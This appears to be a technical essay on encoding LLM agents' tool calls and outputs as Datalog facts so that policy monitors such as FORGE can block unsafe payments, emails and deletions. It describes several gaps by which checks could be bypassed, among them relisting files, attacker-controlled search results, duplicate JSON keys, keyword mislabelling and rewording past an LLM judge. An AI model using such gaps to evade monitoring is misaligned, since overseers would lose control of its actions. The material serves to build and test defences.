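Some computed values can be checked by repeating the computation. FORGE's provenance policy does this when a user asks the agent to delete the largest file. The request doesn't name a file and the listing contains many, so finding the agent's argument in the listing doesn't show that it is the right one. The policy works out the largest file in the listing and requires the argument to equal it. Palumbo and colleagues found two ways around this check. An agent could list the files again after the deletion and delete the next largest, or run a search that returned only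 the attacker's file. They added a rule that denies the call if any listing in the context selects a different file. This rule closes both gaps, but it would also block an agent that had listed one folder before listing the whole drive.

Another approach is to track values while a tool computes them. In the design in Microsoft's *Information Flow Control*, each tool passes labels from its arguments to its result, and the program that runs the agent passes them on to later calls. Databases can track individual rows, and Summers and Wu's *Data Flow Control* (2026) proposes a policy language for how those rows flow through a query. An average salary, for example, needn't match any salary in the table, and DAPLab's *Data Flow Control* (2026) points out that a filter on the output can't establish whether the agent derived such a figure in an allowed way. But this kind of tracking works only for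 computations inside the tool. If the model reads ten salaries and averages them itself, the only evidence is that it had all ten in its context.

Shown-to links therefore record too much influence, and matched values record too little. Extra and missing links have opposite effects on rules that forbid and rules that permit, so an encoder should distinguish shown-to links from matched-value links. Wu and colleagues also separate exact matches from weaker ones, such as shared search terms or column names, which they store only as candidates. They keep links proposed by a language model distinct from the rest. They have hand-annotated 10 traces containing 234 true dependencies, but have so far reported only that the first results are promising.

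With the relations stored separately, a policy can choose its evidence according to the damage that a wrong link would do:

```
may_leak(A, X) :- depends(A, X), sensitive(X).
may_leak(A, X) :- candidate(A, X), sensitive(X).

account_ok(C) :- payee_account(C, V), known_account(V).
```

The leak rules accept any sign of influence, including a weak match, and might send the email to a person for review. The payment rule accepts only an exact match with a trusted list.

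## Nested JSON in arguments and results

Before a rule can compare a payment's account with a trusted list, some code has to find the account. In c4 it is a field of the payee object, which is itself a field of the arguments. The email's arguments (c5) contain a list instead:

```json
{
  "to": ["finance@harrow.example", "ledger@harrow.example"],
  "subject": "Northwind invoice paid",
  "body": "Receipt attached.",
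  "attachment": "receipt.pdf"
}
```

Suppose the subagent also returns its check of the scan (o3) as JSON:

```json
{ "account": "55-0192", "total": { "value": 1840, "currency": "EUR" } }
```

Harrow wants to know whether an email has any outside recipient, whether all its recipients are internal (before a confidential file goes out, say), and whether a payment agrees with a checked invoice:

```
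some_external(C) :- recipient(C, A), not internal(A).
all_internal(C) :- recipient(C, _), not some_external(C).
agrees(C) :- paid(C, P, V, U), invoiced(_, P, V, U).
```

Here `internal` lists Harrow's own addresses, and P, V and U are the account, value and currency. Datalog has no operator for "every", so `all_internal` requires at least one recipient and no outside recipients. The `agrees` rule includes the account because two suppliers can send invoices for the same amount.

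These rules stay the same under every encoding. Only the lines that fill `recipient`, `paid` and `invoiced` change.

### Five encodings of the same arguments

An encoder can give each tool its own relation with fixed columns:

```
money_call(c4, "Northwind Print", "55-0192", 1840, "EUR").
email_call(c5, "Northwind invoice paid", "Receipt attached.", "receipt.pdf").
email_to(c5, 0, "finance@harrow.example").
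email_to(c5, 1, "ledger@harrow.example").
invoice_check(o3, "55-0192", 1840, "EUR").

recipient(C, A) :- email_to(C, _, A).
paid(C, P, V, U) :- money_call(C, _, P, V, U).
invoiced(O, P, V, U) :- invoice_check(O, P, V, U).
```

The recipients need their own relation because a column holds only one constant. This layout gives the shortest rules, but someone has to write relations and encoding code for every tool. Columns are also easy to mix up, such as the payee's name and account. Soufflé, the Datalog engine that FORGE uses, can catch this if the author declares names and accounts as separate subtypes of string. A rule that copies a name into an account column, or an account into a name column, then causes a type error.

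Key-value rows work for any tool. The encoder writes the name of each innermost field with its value (the email's other fields are left out from here on):

```
entry(c4, "name", "Northwind Print").
entry(c4, "account", "55-0192").
entry(c4, "value", 1840).
entry(c4, "currency", "EUR").
entry(c5, "to", "finance@harrow.example").
entry(c5, "to", "ledger@harrow.example").
entry(o3, "account", "55-0192").
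entry(o3, "value", 1840).
entry(o3, "currency", "EUR").
```

recipient(C, A) :- call(C, send_email), entry(C, "to", A).
triple(X, P, V, U) :-
    entry(X, "account", P), entry(X, "value", V), entry(X, "currency", U).
paid(C, P, V, U) :- call(C, send_money), triple(C, P, V, U).
invoiced(O, P, V, U) :-
    output_of(O, D), call(D, run_subagent), triple(O, P, V, U).
```

If send_money also had a `payer` object with an `account` field, these rows wouldn't show which account receives the money. Path-value rows avoid this by recording the whole route to each value:

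```
path(c4, "payee.account", none, "55-0192").
path(c4, "amount.value", none, 1840).
path(c4, "amount.currency", none, "EUR").
path(c5, "to[]", 0, "finance@harrow.example").
path(c5, "to[]", 1, "ledger@harrow.example").
path(o3, "account", none, "55-0192").
path(o3, "total.value", none, 1840).
path(o3, "total.currency", none, "EUR").
```

recipient(C, A) :- path(C, "to[]", _, A).
paid(C, P, V, U) :-
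    path(C, "payee.account", _, P),
    path(C, "amount.value", _, V), path(C, "amount.currency", _, U).
invoiced(O, P, V, U) :-
    path(O, "account", _, P),
    path(O, "total.value", _, V), path(O, "total.currency", _, U).
```

The list position has its own column because, if it were part of the path, the engine would treat `to[0]` and `to[1]` as unrelated names. The recipient rule would then need a line for every possible position or a string function. A simple list needs only one position column, but nested lists need one for each level.

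A tree keeps all the structure. Every object, list and value becomes a node with an invented identifier:

```
root(c4, n1).
field(n1, "payee", n2).
field(n2, "name", n3).       value(n3, "Northwind Print").
field(n2, "account", n4).    value(n4, "55-0192").
field(n1, "amount", n5).
field(n5, "value", n6).      value(n6, 1840).
field(n5, "currency", n7).   value(n7, "EUR").
```

root(c5, n8).
field(n8, "to", n9).
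item(n9, 0, n10).            value(n10, "finance@harrow.example").
item(n9, 1, n11).            value(n11, "ledger@harrow.example").

recipient(C, A) :-
    root(C, R), field(R, "to", L), item(L, _, N), value(N, A).
paid(C, P, V, U) :-
    root(C, R),
    field(R, "payee", E), field(E, "account", X), value(X, P),
    field(R, "amount", M), field(M, "value", Y), value(Y, V),
    field(M, "currency", Z), value(Z, U).
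```

The `paid` rule now joins nine rows, where fixed columns needed one. The rule for `invoiced` has the same shape and joins eight.

Database researchers worked through most of these options when they stored XML documents in relational tables, from the late 1990s on. The tree above is their edge table, and the path column is their path label. They also used interval labels, which help with questions about any depth, such as whether an outside address appears anywhere in the arguments. An edge table needs recursion for that. With interval labels, the encoder numbers the nodes in document order and stores each node's own number and the last number beneath it, so the list n9 gets `span(n9, 9, 11)`. One comparison then replaces the recursion:

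```
inside(N, A) :- span(A, S, E), span(N, T, _), S < T, T <= E.
```

The arguments of a logged call never change, so the usual drawback of interval labels, having to renumber other nodes when one is inserted, doesn't arise.

The remaining option is to keep the JSON as one string, in a row such as `args(c5, "{...}")`, and let external functions read it:

```
recipient(C, A) :- args(C, S), json_item(S, "to", _, A).
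paid(C, P, V, U) :-
    args(C, S), json_get(S, "payee.account", P),
    json_get(S, "amount.value", V), json_get(S, "amount.currency", U).
invoiced(O, P, V, U) :-
    result(O, S), json_get(S, "account", P),
    json_get(S, "total.value", V), json_get(S, "total.currency", U).
```

### Record types

Schäfer, Avgustinov and de Moor, in *Algebraic Data Types for Object-oriented Datalog*, note that plain Datalog makes even a pair of values cumbersome to handle. Some engines therefore extend the language. In Soufflé, a column can hold a record, and a record can contain other records:

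```
.type Payee = [name: symbol, account: symbol]
.type Money = [value: number, currency: symbol]
.type Addresses = [head: symbol, tail: Addresses]

money_rec("c4", ["Northwind Print", "55-0192"], [1840, "EUR"]).
email_rec("c5", ["finance@harrow.example",
                 ["ledger@harrow.example", nil]]).
check_rec("o3", "55-0192", [1840, "EUR"]).

paid(C, P, V, U) :- money_rec(C, [_, P], [V, U]).
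invoiced(O, P, V, U) :- check_rec(O, P, [V, U]).

rest(C, L) :- email_rec(C, L).
rest(C, T) :- rest(C, [_, T]).
recipient(C, A) :- rest(C, [A, _]).
```

In Soufflé, a `symbol` is a string. A list is a record containing its first member and the rest of the list, and it ends in `nil`. Finding the recipients therefore takes recursion, while finding the amounts takes only a pattern. Unlike raw strings, the records for two calls with equal arguments are always equal, even if the model wrote the fields in a different order.

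Zucker notes in *Algebraic Data Types* that evaluation is no longer guaranteed to terminate. The `rest` rules still terminate because they only take lists apart.

| Encoding | Recipient rules | Payment agrees with invoice |
|---|---|---|
| fixed columns | direct | direct |
| key-value rows | direct | direct for one payment, lost for a batch |
| path-value rows with positions | direct | direct |
| tree | direct | direct, but with long joins |
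| raw string | machinery: external functions | machinery: external functions |
| records | machinery: recursion | direct, with record patterns |

### Fields from different list members

Key-value rows fail as soon as one call contains two objects of the same kind. Suppose send_money accepts a list of payments, and c4 pays 1,840 euros to Northwind and 240 to a courier whose account is 73-4410. The subagent has checked both invoices. The encoder writes:

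```
entry(c4, "account", "55-0192").   entry(c4, "value", 1840).
entry(c4, "account", "73-4410").   entry(c4, "value", 240).
entry(c4, "currency", "EUR").
```

Nothing connects an account with its amount, so `paid` derives all four combinations, including 240 euros to Northwind. A policy author might require an invoice for every combination:

```
invoice_for(P, V, U) :- invoiced(_, P, V, U).
violation(C) :- paid(C, P, V, U), not invoice_for(P, V, U).
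```

No invoice asks for 240 euros to Northwind, so this rule flags a correct batch. The author might then relax it and require only that each account has some matching amount:

```
ok(C, P) :- paid(C, P, V, U), invoice_for(P, V, U).
violation(C) :- call(C, send_money), entry(C, "account", P), not ok(C, P).
```

The correct batch now passes, but so does a batch in which the agent swaps the amounts and sends 1,840 euros to the courier. The two batches produce the same five rows, so this is a collision, and rewording the rule won't fix it.

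A column for the list position keeps each account matched with its value. With `entry(c4, 0, "account", "55-0192")` and `entry(c4, 0, "value", 1840)`, a rule can join on the position and derive only the two real payments. The position also keeps equal values in separate rows. Without it, two payments of 240 euros leave a single `value` row, and summing the batch gives 240 instead of 480.

### One reservation's insurance

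Fields can also get mixed up between the results of separate calls. SASY's *Policy Walkthrough*, part of the documentation of the project that distributes FORGE, translates a short airline policy into Datalog. Gold members may cancel any reservation, and other members need travel insurance. The rules read earlier lookups through a relation with three columns, `ToolResultField(tool, field, value)`. Everything is allowed by default, and these rules, slightly rewritten, block cancellations:

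```
violation(C) :-
    call(C, cancel_reservation),
    ToolResultField("get_reservation_details", "insurance", "no"),
    not ToolResultField("get_reservation_details", "membership", "gold").

violation(C) :-
    call(C, cancel_reservation),
    not ToolResultField("get_reservation_details", "insurance", _).
```

The last rule is a guard that makes the agent look up a reservation before it cancels one. However, no column identifies the reservation. Suppose a regular member has an insured reservation R1 and an uninsured one, R2. If the relation pools the fields of every lookup in the conversation, as its columns suggest, the verdicts are:

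| Agent has looked up | Agent cancels | Verdict | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R2 | allowed | violation |
| R1 and R2 | R1 | blocked | allowed |
| R1 and R2 | R2 | blocked | violation |

R1's insurance wrongly allows the cancellation of R2 only if the agent never looked up R2. Once the agent has looked up both, R2's missing insurance wrongly blocks the cancellation of R1.

To fix this, the encoder can write `lookup(O, R)` when output O describes reservation R, and `cancels(C, R)` for the reservation that a call would cancel:

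```
may_cancel(R) :- lookup(O, R), entry(O, "insurance", "yes").
may_cancel(R) :- lookup(O, R), entry(O, "membership", "gold").
violation(C) :- cancels(C, R), not may_cancel(R).
```

A reservation that the agent hasn't looked up has no `may_cancel` row, so these rules don't need a separate guard. The airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote by hand also passes the reservation's identifier to its conditions.

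Testing may not reveal the missing column. SASY's *Confidence Report (experimental)* describes a tool that generates test scenarios for a translated policy. The airline demo's policy passed all 25 scenarios the tool generated. The scenarios vary membership, insurance and cabin class, but the published table has no column for which reservation the agent looked up, and a test with one reservation can't detect confusion between two.

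Language models often make this mistake when they write policies. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* tested ten translations of a longer airline policy on five tasks. In task 43, the user asks to cancel a basic-economy reservation after the agent has seen an unrelated business-class one. Nine of the ten translations allowed the cancellation because of the other reservation. The tenth happened to include the identifier. The five translations made from the policy's original wording scored zero on this task. The hand-written policy passed all five trials.

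The reason for the scores is less certain than the count of faulty rules. SASY's expected outcome for task 43 is that the agent refuses, but in Palumbo and colleagues' translation experiment, policies that blocked a permitted cancellation caused the failures on a task with the same number.

### Paired lists

Positions matter even more when a tool takes two lists and matches them by order. In the retail part of τ²-Bench, the tool that changes an order takes a list of old items and a list of replacements. Suppose a customer wants a large shirt instead of a medium one and a red mug instead of a blue one:

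```
old_item(c9, 0, "shirt-M").     new_item(c9, 0, "shirt-L").
old_item(c9, 1, "mug-blue").    new_item(c9, 1, "mug-red").
```

If the agent lists the replacements in the opposite order, the shop will try to replace a shirt with a mug. Without the position column, both orders produce the same facts.

FORGE's retail policy uses a relation called `ModifyItemPair`, with columns for the call, the position, the old item and the new item. An encoder can derive it with a join:

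```
ModifyItemPair(C, I, Old, New) :- old_item(C, I, Old), new_item(C, I, New).

violation(C) :- ModifyItemPair(C, I, _, _), not ItemPairOk(C, I).
violation(C) :- ModifyItemPair(C, _, X, X).
```

`ItemPairOk` holds if the replacement is an available variant of the same product. The last rule matches when the agent replaces an item with itself, because X appears in both columns.

If there are three old items and two replacements, the join produces no row for the unpaired third old item, so neither rule checks it. FORGE's policy therefore also requires both lists to be non-empty and equally long. In the retail trials, FORGE denied 20 calls that included unchanged items and seven with empty or unequal lists.

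### Checks with nothing to check

A rule that looks for a bad value passes vacuously when there is no value at all. That is why FORGE's provenance policy has a separate rule for tainted calls with an empty destination:

```
violation(A) :-
    sink(A), tainted(A),
    has_destination_field(A), not has_dest_value(A).
```

The condition `has_destination_field` has to come from the tool's definition, because the call's arguments don't include missing fields. Without that condition, the rule would also block tools that never take a destination.

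The same problem affects `all_internal`. Suppose `recipient` reads only `to`, and the agent sends an email with an empty `to` list and an outside address in `bcc`. The rule finds no outside recipient, but the condition `recipient(C, _)` prevents the email from counting as internal. If an author drops that condition as redundant, the email passes. Even with the condition, an email with one internal address in `to` and an outside address in `bcc` still counts as internal, so `recipient` also needs a line for `bcc`.

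Sometimes a policy skips missing values on purpose. FORGE's retail policy checks that a change to an order uses the original payment method, but only if the argument isn't an empty string. That is harmless if the tool rejects a call without a payment method. If the tool chose a default card instead, the rule wouldn't check that card.

### Absent, null and empty

JSON can leave a field out, set it to `null`, or give it an empty list or an empty string. Suppose Harrow's email tool copies every message to an outside archiving service unless the call specifies other hidden recipients:

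| In the JSON | What the tool does | Key-value rows | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| no `bcc` field | copies the archive | no row | no edge |
| `"bcc": null` | copies the archive | a row with the constant `null` | an edge to a null node |
| `"bcc": []` | copies nobody | no row | an edge to a list with no items |
| `"bcc": ""` | rejects the call | a row with an empty string | an edge to an empty string |

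Key-value rows represent a missing field and an empty list the same way, although only one of them sends the message outside the firm. The tree distinguishes all four cases if the encoder labels the null node as null and the list node as a list. Every Soufflé record type includes `nil`, which already marks the end of a list, so an encoder that also uses `nil` for a missing field makes it indistinguishable from an empty list again. Soufflé's algebraic data types avoid this because they let a value take one of several named forms, so a missing field can have its own.

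Even the tree doesn't contain the archive's address, because the tool adds it after the agent has written the call. The encoder can supply defaults from the tool's definition:

```
recipient(C, A) :-
    call(C, T), default(T, "bcc", A), not sets(C, "bcc").
```

Here `sets` should hold for a list but not for `null`, since the tool treats `null` like a missing field. Some encoders write the default into the call's arguments instead, which makes every rule shorter but hides whether the agent chose the value. Policies about where data goes need the default, but those about the agent's decisions should ignore it.

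### 1840 and "1840"

The key-value facts above put the number 1840 and the string "EUR" in the same column. Soufflé doesn't allow this, because each column has one type. An encoder can use separate tables for numbers and strings, convert everything to strings, or define a type with several forms:

```
.type Value = Num {n: number} | Str {s: symbol} | Null {}

entry("c4", "value", $Num(1840)).
entry("c4", "currency", $Str("EUR")).
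```

Suppose the subagent returns the invoice's value as the string "1840.00". If the encoder has converted everything to strings, "1840" and "1840.00" are different constants, so `agrees` fails and a correct payment looks wrong. With separate columns for numbers and strings, Soufflé reports a type error before the policy runs. Other engines are less strict. CozoDB, a database with a Datalog query language, treats values of different types as unequal, according to its *Functions and operators* documentation. A rule that requires equal amounts then raises a false alarm, and a rule that forbids paying the same amount twice misses the repeat, both without an error message.

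Soufflé has functions such as `to_number` and `to_float` for converting strings. The cast `as(V, number)` looks similar, but it returns the number that the engine uses internally to represent the string, which can change from one run to the next. A policy that used the cast on "1840" would compare the payment with an arbitrary value.

Storing money as whole cents avoids the difference between 1840 and 1840.00, but Soufflé's numbers have 32 bits by default, so the largest amount they can hold is 2,147,483,647 cents, or about 21.5 million euros. A 32-bit floating-point number is worse, because it represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million. Soufflé can be built with 64-bit numbers, which Harrow would also want for long order numbers.

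### Arguments that don't parse

Models sometimes write arguments that aren't valid JSON. In one AgentDojo run under FORGE's provenance policy, this caused an error in the benchmark's parser. Palumbo and colleagues' scoring counted the run as a successful attack, although no attack had taken place.

If an encoder can't parse a call's arguments, it may write a `call` row but no argument rows, and the call then passes every rule that looks for a bad argument. The encoder should write a row such as `malformed(C)`, and the policy should block these calls. Otherwise, a tool with a more lenient parser might still make a payment that the rules couldn't check.

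Text that does parse can also mean different things to different programs. If an object contains the field `to` twice, many parsers keep the last value, but some keep the first. If the encoder keeps finance's address and the tool keeps a stranger's, the monitor will approve the wrong email. The safest approach is to parse the arguments once and pass the same object to both the monitor and the tool. The example in SASY's *Quick Start* instead passes the reservation's identifier to the monitor in a JSON string, then writes the identifier again in the code that cancels the reservation. The two match in this short demonstration, but in a real program a developer could change one and forget the other.

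### What an external function needs first

If the JSON is stored as raw strings, each rule that reads it depends on functions, and an engine can call a function only when it already has the inputs. *Functional Programming with Datalog* (2022) gives the example `inc(X, Y) :- Y=X+1`. Soufflé rejects this rule because nothing in its body supplies X. If the engine accepted it, the relation would contain a row for every number. For the same reason, `json_get(S, "amount.value", V)` works only if another condition, here `args(C, S)`, supplies the string S.

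A variable that appears only inside a calculation doesn't count as supplied either. In the Fibonacci example in Soufflé's documentation, a rule that reads `fib(idx-1, x)` and `fib(idx-2, y)` fails because the engine won't work backwards from a stored number to find `idx`. Shifting every index up by one fixes the rule, which then reads `fib(idx, x)` and `fib(idx-1, y)` and writes `fib(idx+1, x+y)`. Rules that compare neighbouring list positions need the same adjustment.

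Becker and Mackay turn this into a check that a program can run before the policy is used. A mode marks each column of an external relation as an input or an output, and every input must come from conditions further left in the rule or from the inputs to the rule itself. In `json_get`, the string and the path are inputs and the value is an output. A relation can have several modes. To find which field contains an outside address, a policy author needs a mode with the path as an output, and the external code must then list every path in the string.

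Lists cause a further difficulty in Soufflé, whose user-defined functions return a single value. The function `json_item`, as used above, returns a row for every recipient, so it has to be rewritten to take a position and return one address:

```
pos(C, 0) :- args(C, S), @json_len(S, "to") > 0.
pos(C, I+1) :- pos(C, I), args(C, S), I+1 < @json_len(S, "to").
recipient(C, @json_item(S, "to", I)) :- pos(C, I), args(C, S).
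```

`@` marks a user-defined function. The recursion stops at the end of the list, but Becker and Mackay's check would still reject it because the recursive rule uses addition, which has infinitely many possible results. Soufflé accepts such rules, so the programmer must make sure they stop.

Soufflé also requires a function to return the same result for the same input. A JSON parser does this, but a query to a live staff directory may not. Functions can also fail. *Foreign Functions*, from the documentation of Scallop, another Datalog-based language, gives the example of an index beyond the end of a list. If a failed function produces no row, a rule that forbids outside recipients misses the email.

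Moving the JSON into functions also moves part of the policy out of Datalog. According to SASY's *Translate a Policy*, the SASY translator writes an additional C++ file when a policy needs content matching or date arithmetic. Reviewers of such a policy have to read both the Datalog and the C++.

### When a tool's definition changes

Tools change more often than policies do, and each encoding breaks in its own way:

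| Change to the tool | Fixed columns | Key-value rows | Paths or tree | Raw string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `to` becomes `recipients` | encoder needs an update | rules find nothing | rules find nothing | functions find nothing |
| a new `bcc` field | encoder drops it | a row that no rule reads | a row that no rule reads | text that no function reads |
| `amount` moves inside a `payment` object | encoder needs an update | rules still work | rules find nothing | functions find nothing |
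| `value` changes from euros to cents | wrong amount | wrong amount | wrong amount | wrong amount |

With fixed columns, the encoder can stop with an error when an expected field is missing. With a generic encoding, it keeps writing rows, and the rules stop matching without an error. If `to` is renamed `recipients`, `some_external` misses every outside address, while a policy that requires `all_internal` blocks every email, which at least reveals the fault.

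A new field is harder to notice because all the old rules still work. In Invariant Labs' rule language, a condition on a call to `send_email` can test the `to` argument against a pattern, and it places no requirement on arguments that it doesn't name. If the tool later gains a `bcc` field, the rule continues to check `to` and ignores the hidden copies. An encoding that records every field name can at least flag the change:

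```
violation(C) :-
    call(C, T), root(C, R), field(R, K, _), not known_field(T, K).
```

This blocks any call with a top-level field that nobody has reviewed. Fixed columns can't support the rule unless the encoder also records the fields it drops. None of the encodings shows the change from euros to cents, because the field's name and type stay the same. To detect that change, the policy needs a record of the tool's version.

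## Free text and the labels computed from it

After an encoder splits the JSON into fields, some values are still plain text, such as an email's body or the employee's answer. Several of Harrow's test violations, such as an unapproved payment or the disclosure of a confidential document, depend on what that text means.

### Four ways to treat an email's body

Suppose Harrow has a confidential plan to close its northern warehouse, and the agent must not reveal it to outsiders. A policy author could write the rule in any of these ways:

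```
% opaque string
violation(C) :- some_external(C), body(C, T), confidential(T).

% pattern test
violation(C) :- some_external(C), body(C, T),
    str_contains(T, "warehouse closure").

% label computed before the rules run
violation(C) :- some_external(C),
    label(C, closure_plan, _, _, S, _, _), S >= 0.5.

% language model called from the rule
violation(C) :- some_external(C), body(C, T),
    llm_check("Does this text reveal a plan to close a warehouse?", T).
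```

The opaque string matches only if the whole body is identical to a stored text, so adding a greeting prevents a match. The pattern test finds its phrase anywhere in the body, but it misses "deliveries to the north will end in spring". A trained detector or a language model might recognize that sentence.

| Treatment | Checking the same run again | Paraphrases | Where the cutoff is |
|---|---|---|---|
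| opaque string | same verdict | missed | no cutoff |
| pattern test | same verdict while the pattern stays the same | missed unless someone listed the wording | no cutoff |
| stored label | same verdict, even if the detector is random | sometimes found | in the rule, if the row keeps the score |
| model call | verdict may change | sometimes found | inside the model's answer |

A stored label needs more columns than its name. For the employee's answer, a detector of consent might produce this row:

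```
label(m5, consent, 0, 13, 0.94, "consent-tagger", 3).
```

The columns hold the event, the label, the start and end of the matching text, the score, and the detector's name and version. The start and end show a reviewer which words produced the label. The version lets Harrow keep old rows alongside new ones after upgrading the detector. Without the version, an old run could get a new verdict and nobody could tell whether the rules or the detector had changed.

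### What rules miss without reading the text

A test on the R-Judge benchmark gives a rough idea of how much a monitor misses if it ignores the meaning of text. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed all 571 of the benchmark's labelled records of agent runs, 301 unsafe and 270 safe, against five generic rules. Each rule requires earlier approval for one kind of risky call: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device.

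The rules flagged 71 of the unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of the safe ones (16.3%). About 62% of the flagged records were therefore unsafe, compared with 53% of the whole collection, so a flag was only weak evidence that a record was unsafe. The same rules flagged 71.8% of the attack chains in STAC. According to the study, the rate is lower in R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve harms such as privacy leaks, misinformation and unsafe advice, which leave no trace in the structure of the calls.

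The study presents the result as a bound on structural rules in general, which is a little too strong. In one unsafe R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog walker permanent access to a smart lock without consent. The five generic rules miss it, but the study's rule specifically for permanent access catches it. More specific structural rules could therefore flag more than 23.6% of the unsafe records, though none could detect bad advice in a final answer.

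### A missing label under "not"

A label can be missing because the text is harmless, because the detector made a mistake, or because the detector never ran. Under the closed world convention, a rule treats all three the same way. An encoder can at least separate out the last case by writing a row for every completed scan:

```
violation(C) :-
    some_external(C), body(C, _), not scanned(C, "plan-detector", 3).
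```

This rule blocks an outgoing email if the detector crashed or wasn't installed. No extra row can show whether a label is absent because the text is harmless or because the detector made a mistake. Like any missing row, a missed label lets the email out under the warehouse rule but blocks a legitimate action under a rule that requires the label.

Palumbo and colleagues ran into the second problem. Their airline policies use text detectors to find the customer's reason for cancelling. In one task, the detectors in both the hand-written policy and a machine-translated one failed to recognize the customer's phrasing. The hand-written policy still allowed the cancellation, because a covered reason is only one of several ways to qualify. The translated policy blocked it, even though the customer was entitled to cancel, because it required a recognized reason for every cancellation.

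Testing hadn't revealed the fault. Every translated policy agreed with a language-model judge on all the decisions recorded while the policy was being written. But the recorded run contained only three cancellation decisions, and the judge considered all three violations. A rule that refused every cancellation would also have agreed with the judge on all three. To test a detector that a rule requires, Harrow needs examples in which the action should go ahead.

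A false match is more dangerous than a missed one when the label grants permission. For example, FORGE's policy for sharing project data looks for the string "approved", which "not approved" also contains, in the result of an approval tool. Palumbo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a refusal leaves no approval signal in the record, but a tool that returned refusals as text could still produce a false match.

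### Tool names are text too

A generic rule about deletions or payments has to know which tools delete or pay. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the encoder decides this by looking for keywords in each tool's name. To measure its accuracy, the study labelled 54 tool names by hand, without looking at any detection results:

| Kind of tool | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Missed labels |
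|---|---|---|---|
| destructive | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| switches off a protection | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| financial | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| sends data out | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| operates or configures something | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| total | 27 | 3 | 5 |

Precision, the share of the encoder's labels that were correct, was 27/30, or 0.90. Recall, the share of the true labels that it found, was 27/32, or 0.84. Each mistake repeats in every run that uses the mislabeled tool, so a rule about outgoing data would never apply to the two outgoing tools that the keywords missed.

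An earlier version of the keyword list had a worse fault: it included "ack", meant for tools that acknowledge something, which also matches the end of "Slack". The encoder therefore counted as approvals 595 calls that invited people to a Slack workspace or removed them from it. Each false approval kept every later rule in its run from firing. After this error and a similar one were corrected, detection of successful attacks in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. The corrected list still includes "grant", so a tool called `grant_access` would count as an approval.

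Better labels can increase false alarms as well as detections. When the study replaced the keyword labels of the 54 tools with its hand-written ones, detection of successful AgentDojo attacks rose from 70.1% to 79.9%. Alarms on harmless runs also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%, because ordinary tasks use the same tools as attacks.

Harrow has only a handful of tools and can label them by hand. In FORGE's provenance policy, the operator also labels tools by hand, assigning an effect such as deletion or cancellation to each consequential tool. Keywords are more useful for auditing logs from many different agents, where nobody has reviewed all the tools.

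### Asking a language model from inside a rule

FORGE's policy for a personal assistant has to keep private reasons out of answers about its owner's availability. Palumbo and colleagues do this with a function, `llm_check`, that sends a question and a text to a language model. Simplified, the rule is:

```
violation(A) :-
    answer(A, "personal", Asker, Text), Asker != "personal",
    llm_check("Does this give reasons for being unavailable?", Text).
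```

The full question also lists what the model should look for, including medical appointments, family obligations, emotional state and any named activity. In the example, a manager asks whether Alex is free for a meeting this week. The first answer mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress about a failed client pitch, and the rule blocks it. The second answer gives only the times Alex is busy or free, and it passes.

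No keyword list could cover every private reason, so a model is a sensible choice. But Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the check is inherently probabilistic and that a cleverly worded answer could get past it, which would be a privacy breach. They describe the error rate under attack as an open problem, and the case study is a worked example that measures no error rate. Ordinary rules limit the damage somewhat, because they allow only four of the twelve possible pairings of one agent asking another.

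The direction of the question also matters. As written, the rule blocks an answer only when the model says "yes". If the call to the model fails and produces no row, the answer goes out. A safer version requires a positive finding:

```
times_only(A) :-
    answer(A, _, _, Text),
    llm_check("Does this state only dates and times?", Text).
violation(A) :-
    answer(A, "personal", Asker, _), Asker != "personal",
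    not times_only(A).
```

A failed call now blocks the answer, at the price of more false alarms. Neither version helps if the model misreads the text.

Each retry gives the check another chance to miss a hint. Suppose it misses a remaining hint one time in ten, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits four rewordings, each still containing the hint, then has a 34% chance of getting at least one through. FORGE reduces this risk by letting the agent rewrite only from its rejected answer, so it can't bring in further secrets. But the rejected answer still contains the private reasons.

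Tiffany and colleagues use a similar check in Sapien. A policy can call a language model with a yes-or-no question about the values it is checking, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. The answer depends on both texts, so it couldn't come from a label computed from the email alone. Calling the model from inside the rule can also save money if the engine makes the call only after the cheaper conditions have matched.

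Sapien keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes its policies, because its designers don't assume this model can resist planted instructions. The judging model doesn't have this protection, since it has to read the text it judges. An attacker can't change the question the model is asked, but may still influence its answer through that text. Tiffany and colleagues call these checks best-effort.

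The main problem with model calls in audits is that the same text can get different answers on different days. Harrow can solve this by storing each answer with the question, the text's identifier and the model's version. The stored answer is then a label like any other, and a later check of the same run gives the same verdict, though that verdict may be wrong.

### Scores turned into yes or no

Most detectors return a score, but in ordinary Datalog a fact is either present or absent. If the encoder writes a `sensitive` row only for scores of at least 0.5, a text that scores 0.45 and one that scores 0.01 both get no row. Adding a `score` column and storing every score preserves the difference, but a rule that tests `S >= 0.5` still discards it.

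*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* shows how testing each message against a cutoff can hide a violation. An agent wants to call an outside service after reading two messages. A detector gives the first a probability of 0.45 of referring to a protected company, and the second 0.25. A rule that tests each message separately against a cutoff of 0.5 allows the call. But the policy forbids the call if either message refers to the company. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, if the two are independent. If they may be dependent, it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70.

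The paper therefore attaches probabilities to the base facts and carries them through the Datalog rules. It calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with those facts and compares it with a cutoff.

In another of its examples, an agent redacts file a, merges the result with file b and sends the merged file out:

```
0.9 :: sensitive(a).
0.2 :: sensitive(b).
0.1 :: redact_fail.
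```

The merged file is sensitive if b is sensitive, or if a is sensitive and the redaction failed. The second case has a probability of at most 0.1, because the redaction fails at most that often. In the worst case, it reaches 0.1 and never overlaps with b being sensitive, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the three facts were independent, the risk would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. A policy that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would therefore block the file under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the independence assumption.

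Text detectors are unlikely to fail independently. If a redaction tool misses a name once, it will probably miss it again when rerun on the same file. Multiplying the two failure rates would greatly overstate how much the second run helps.

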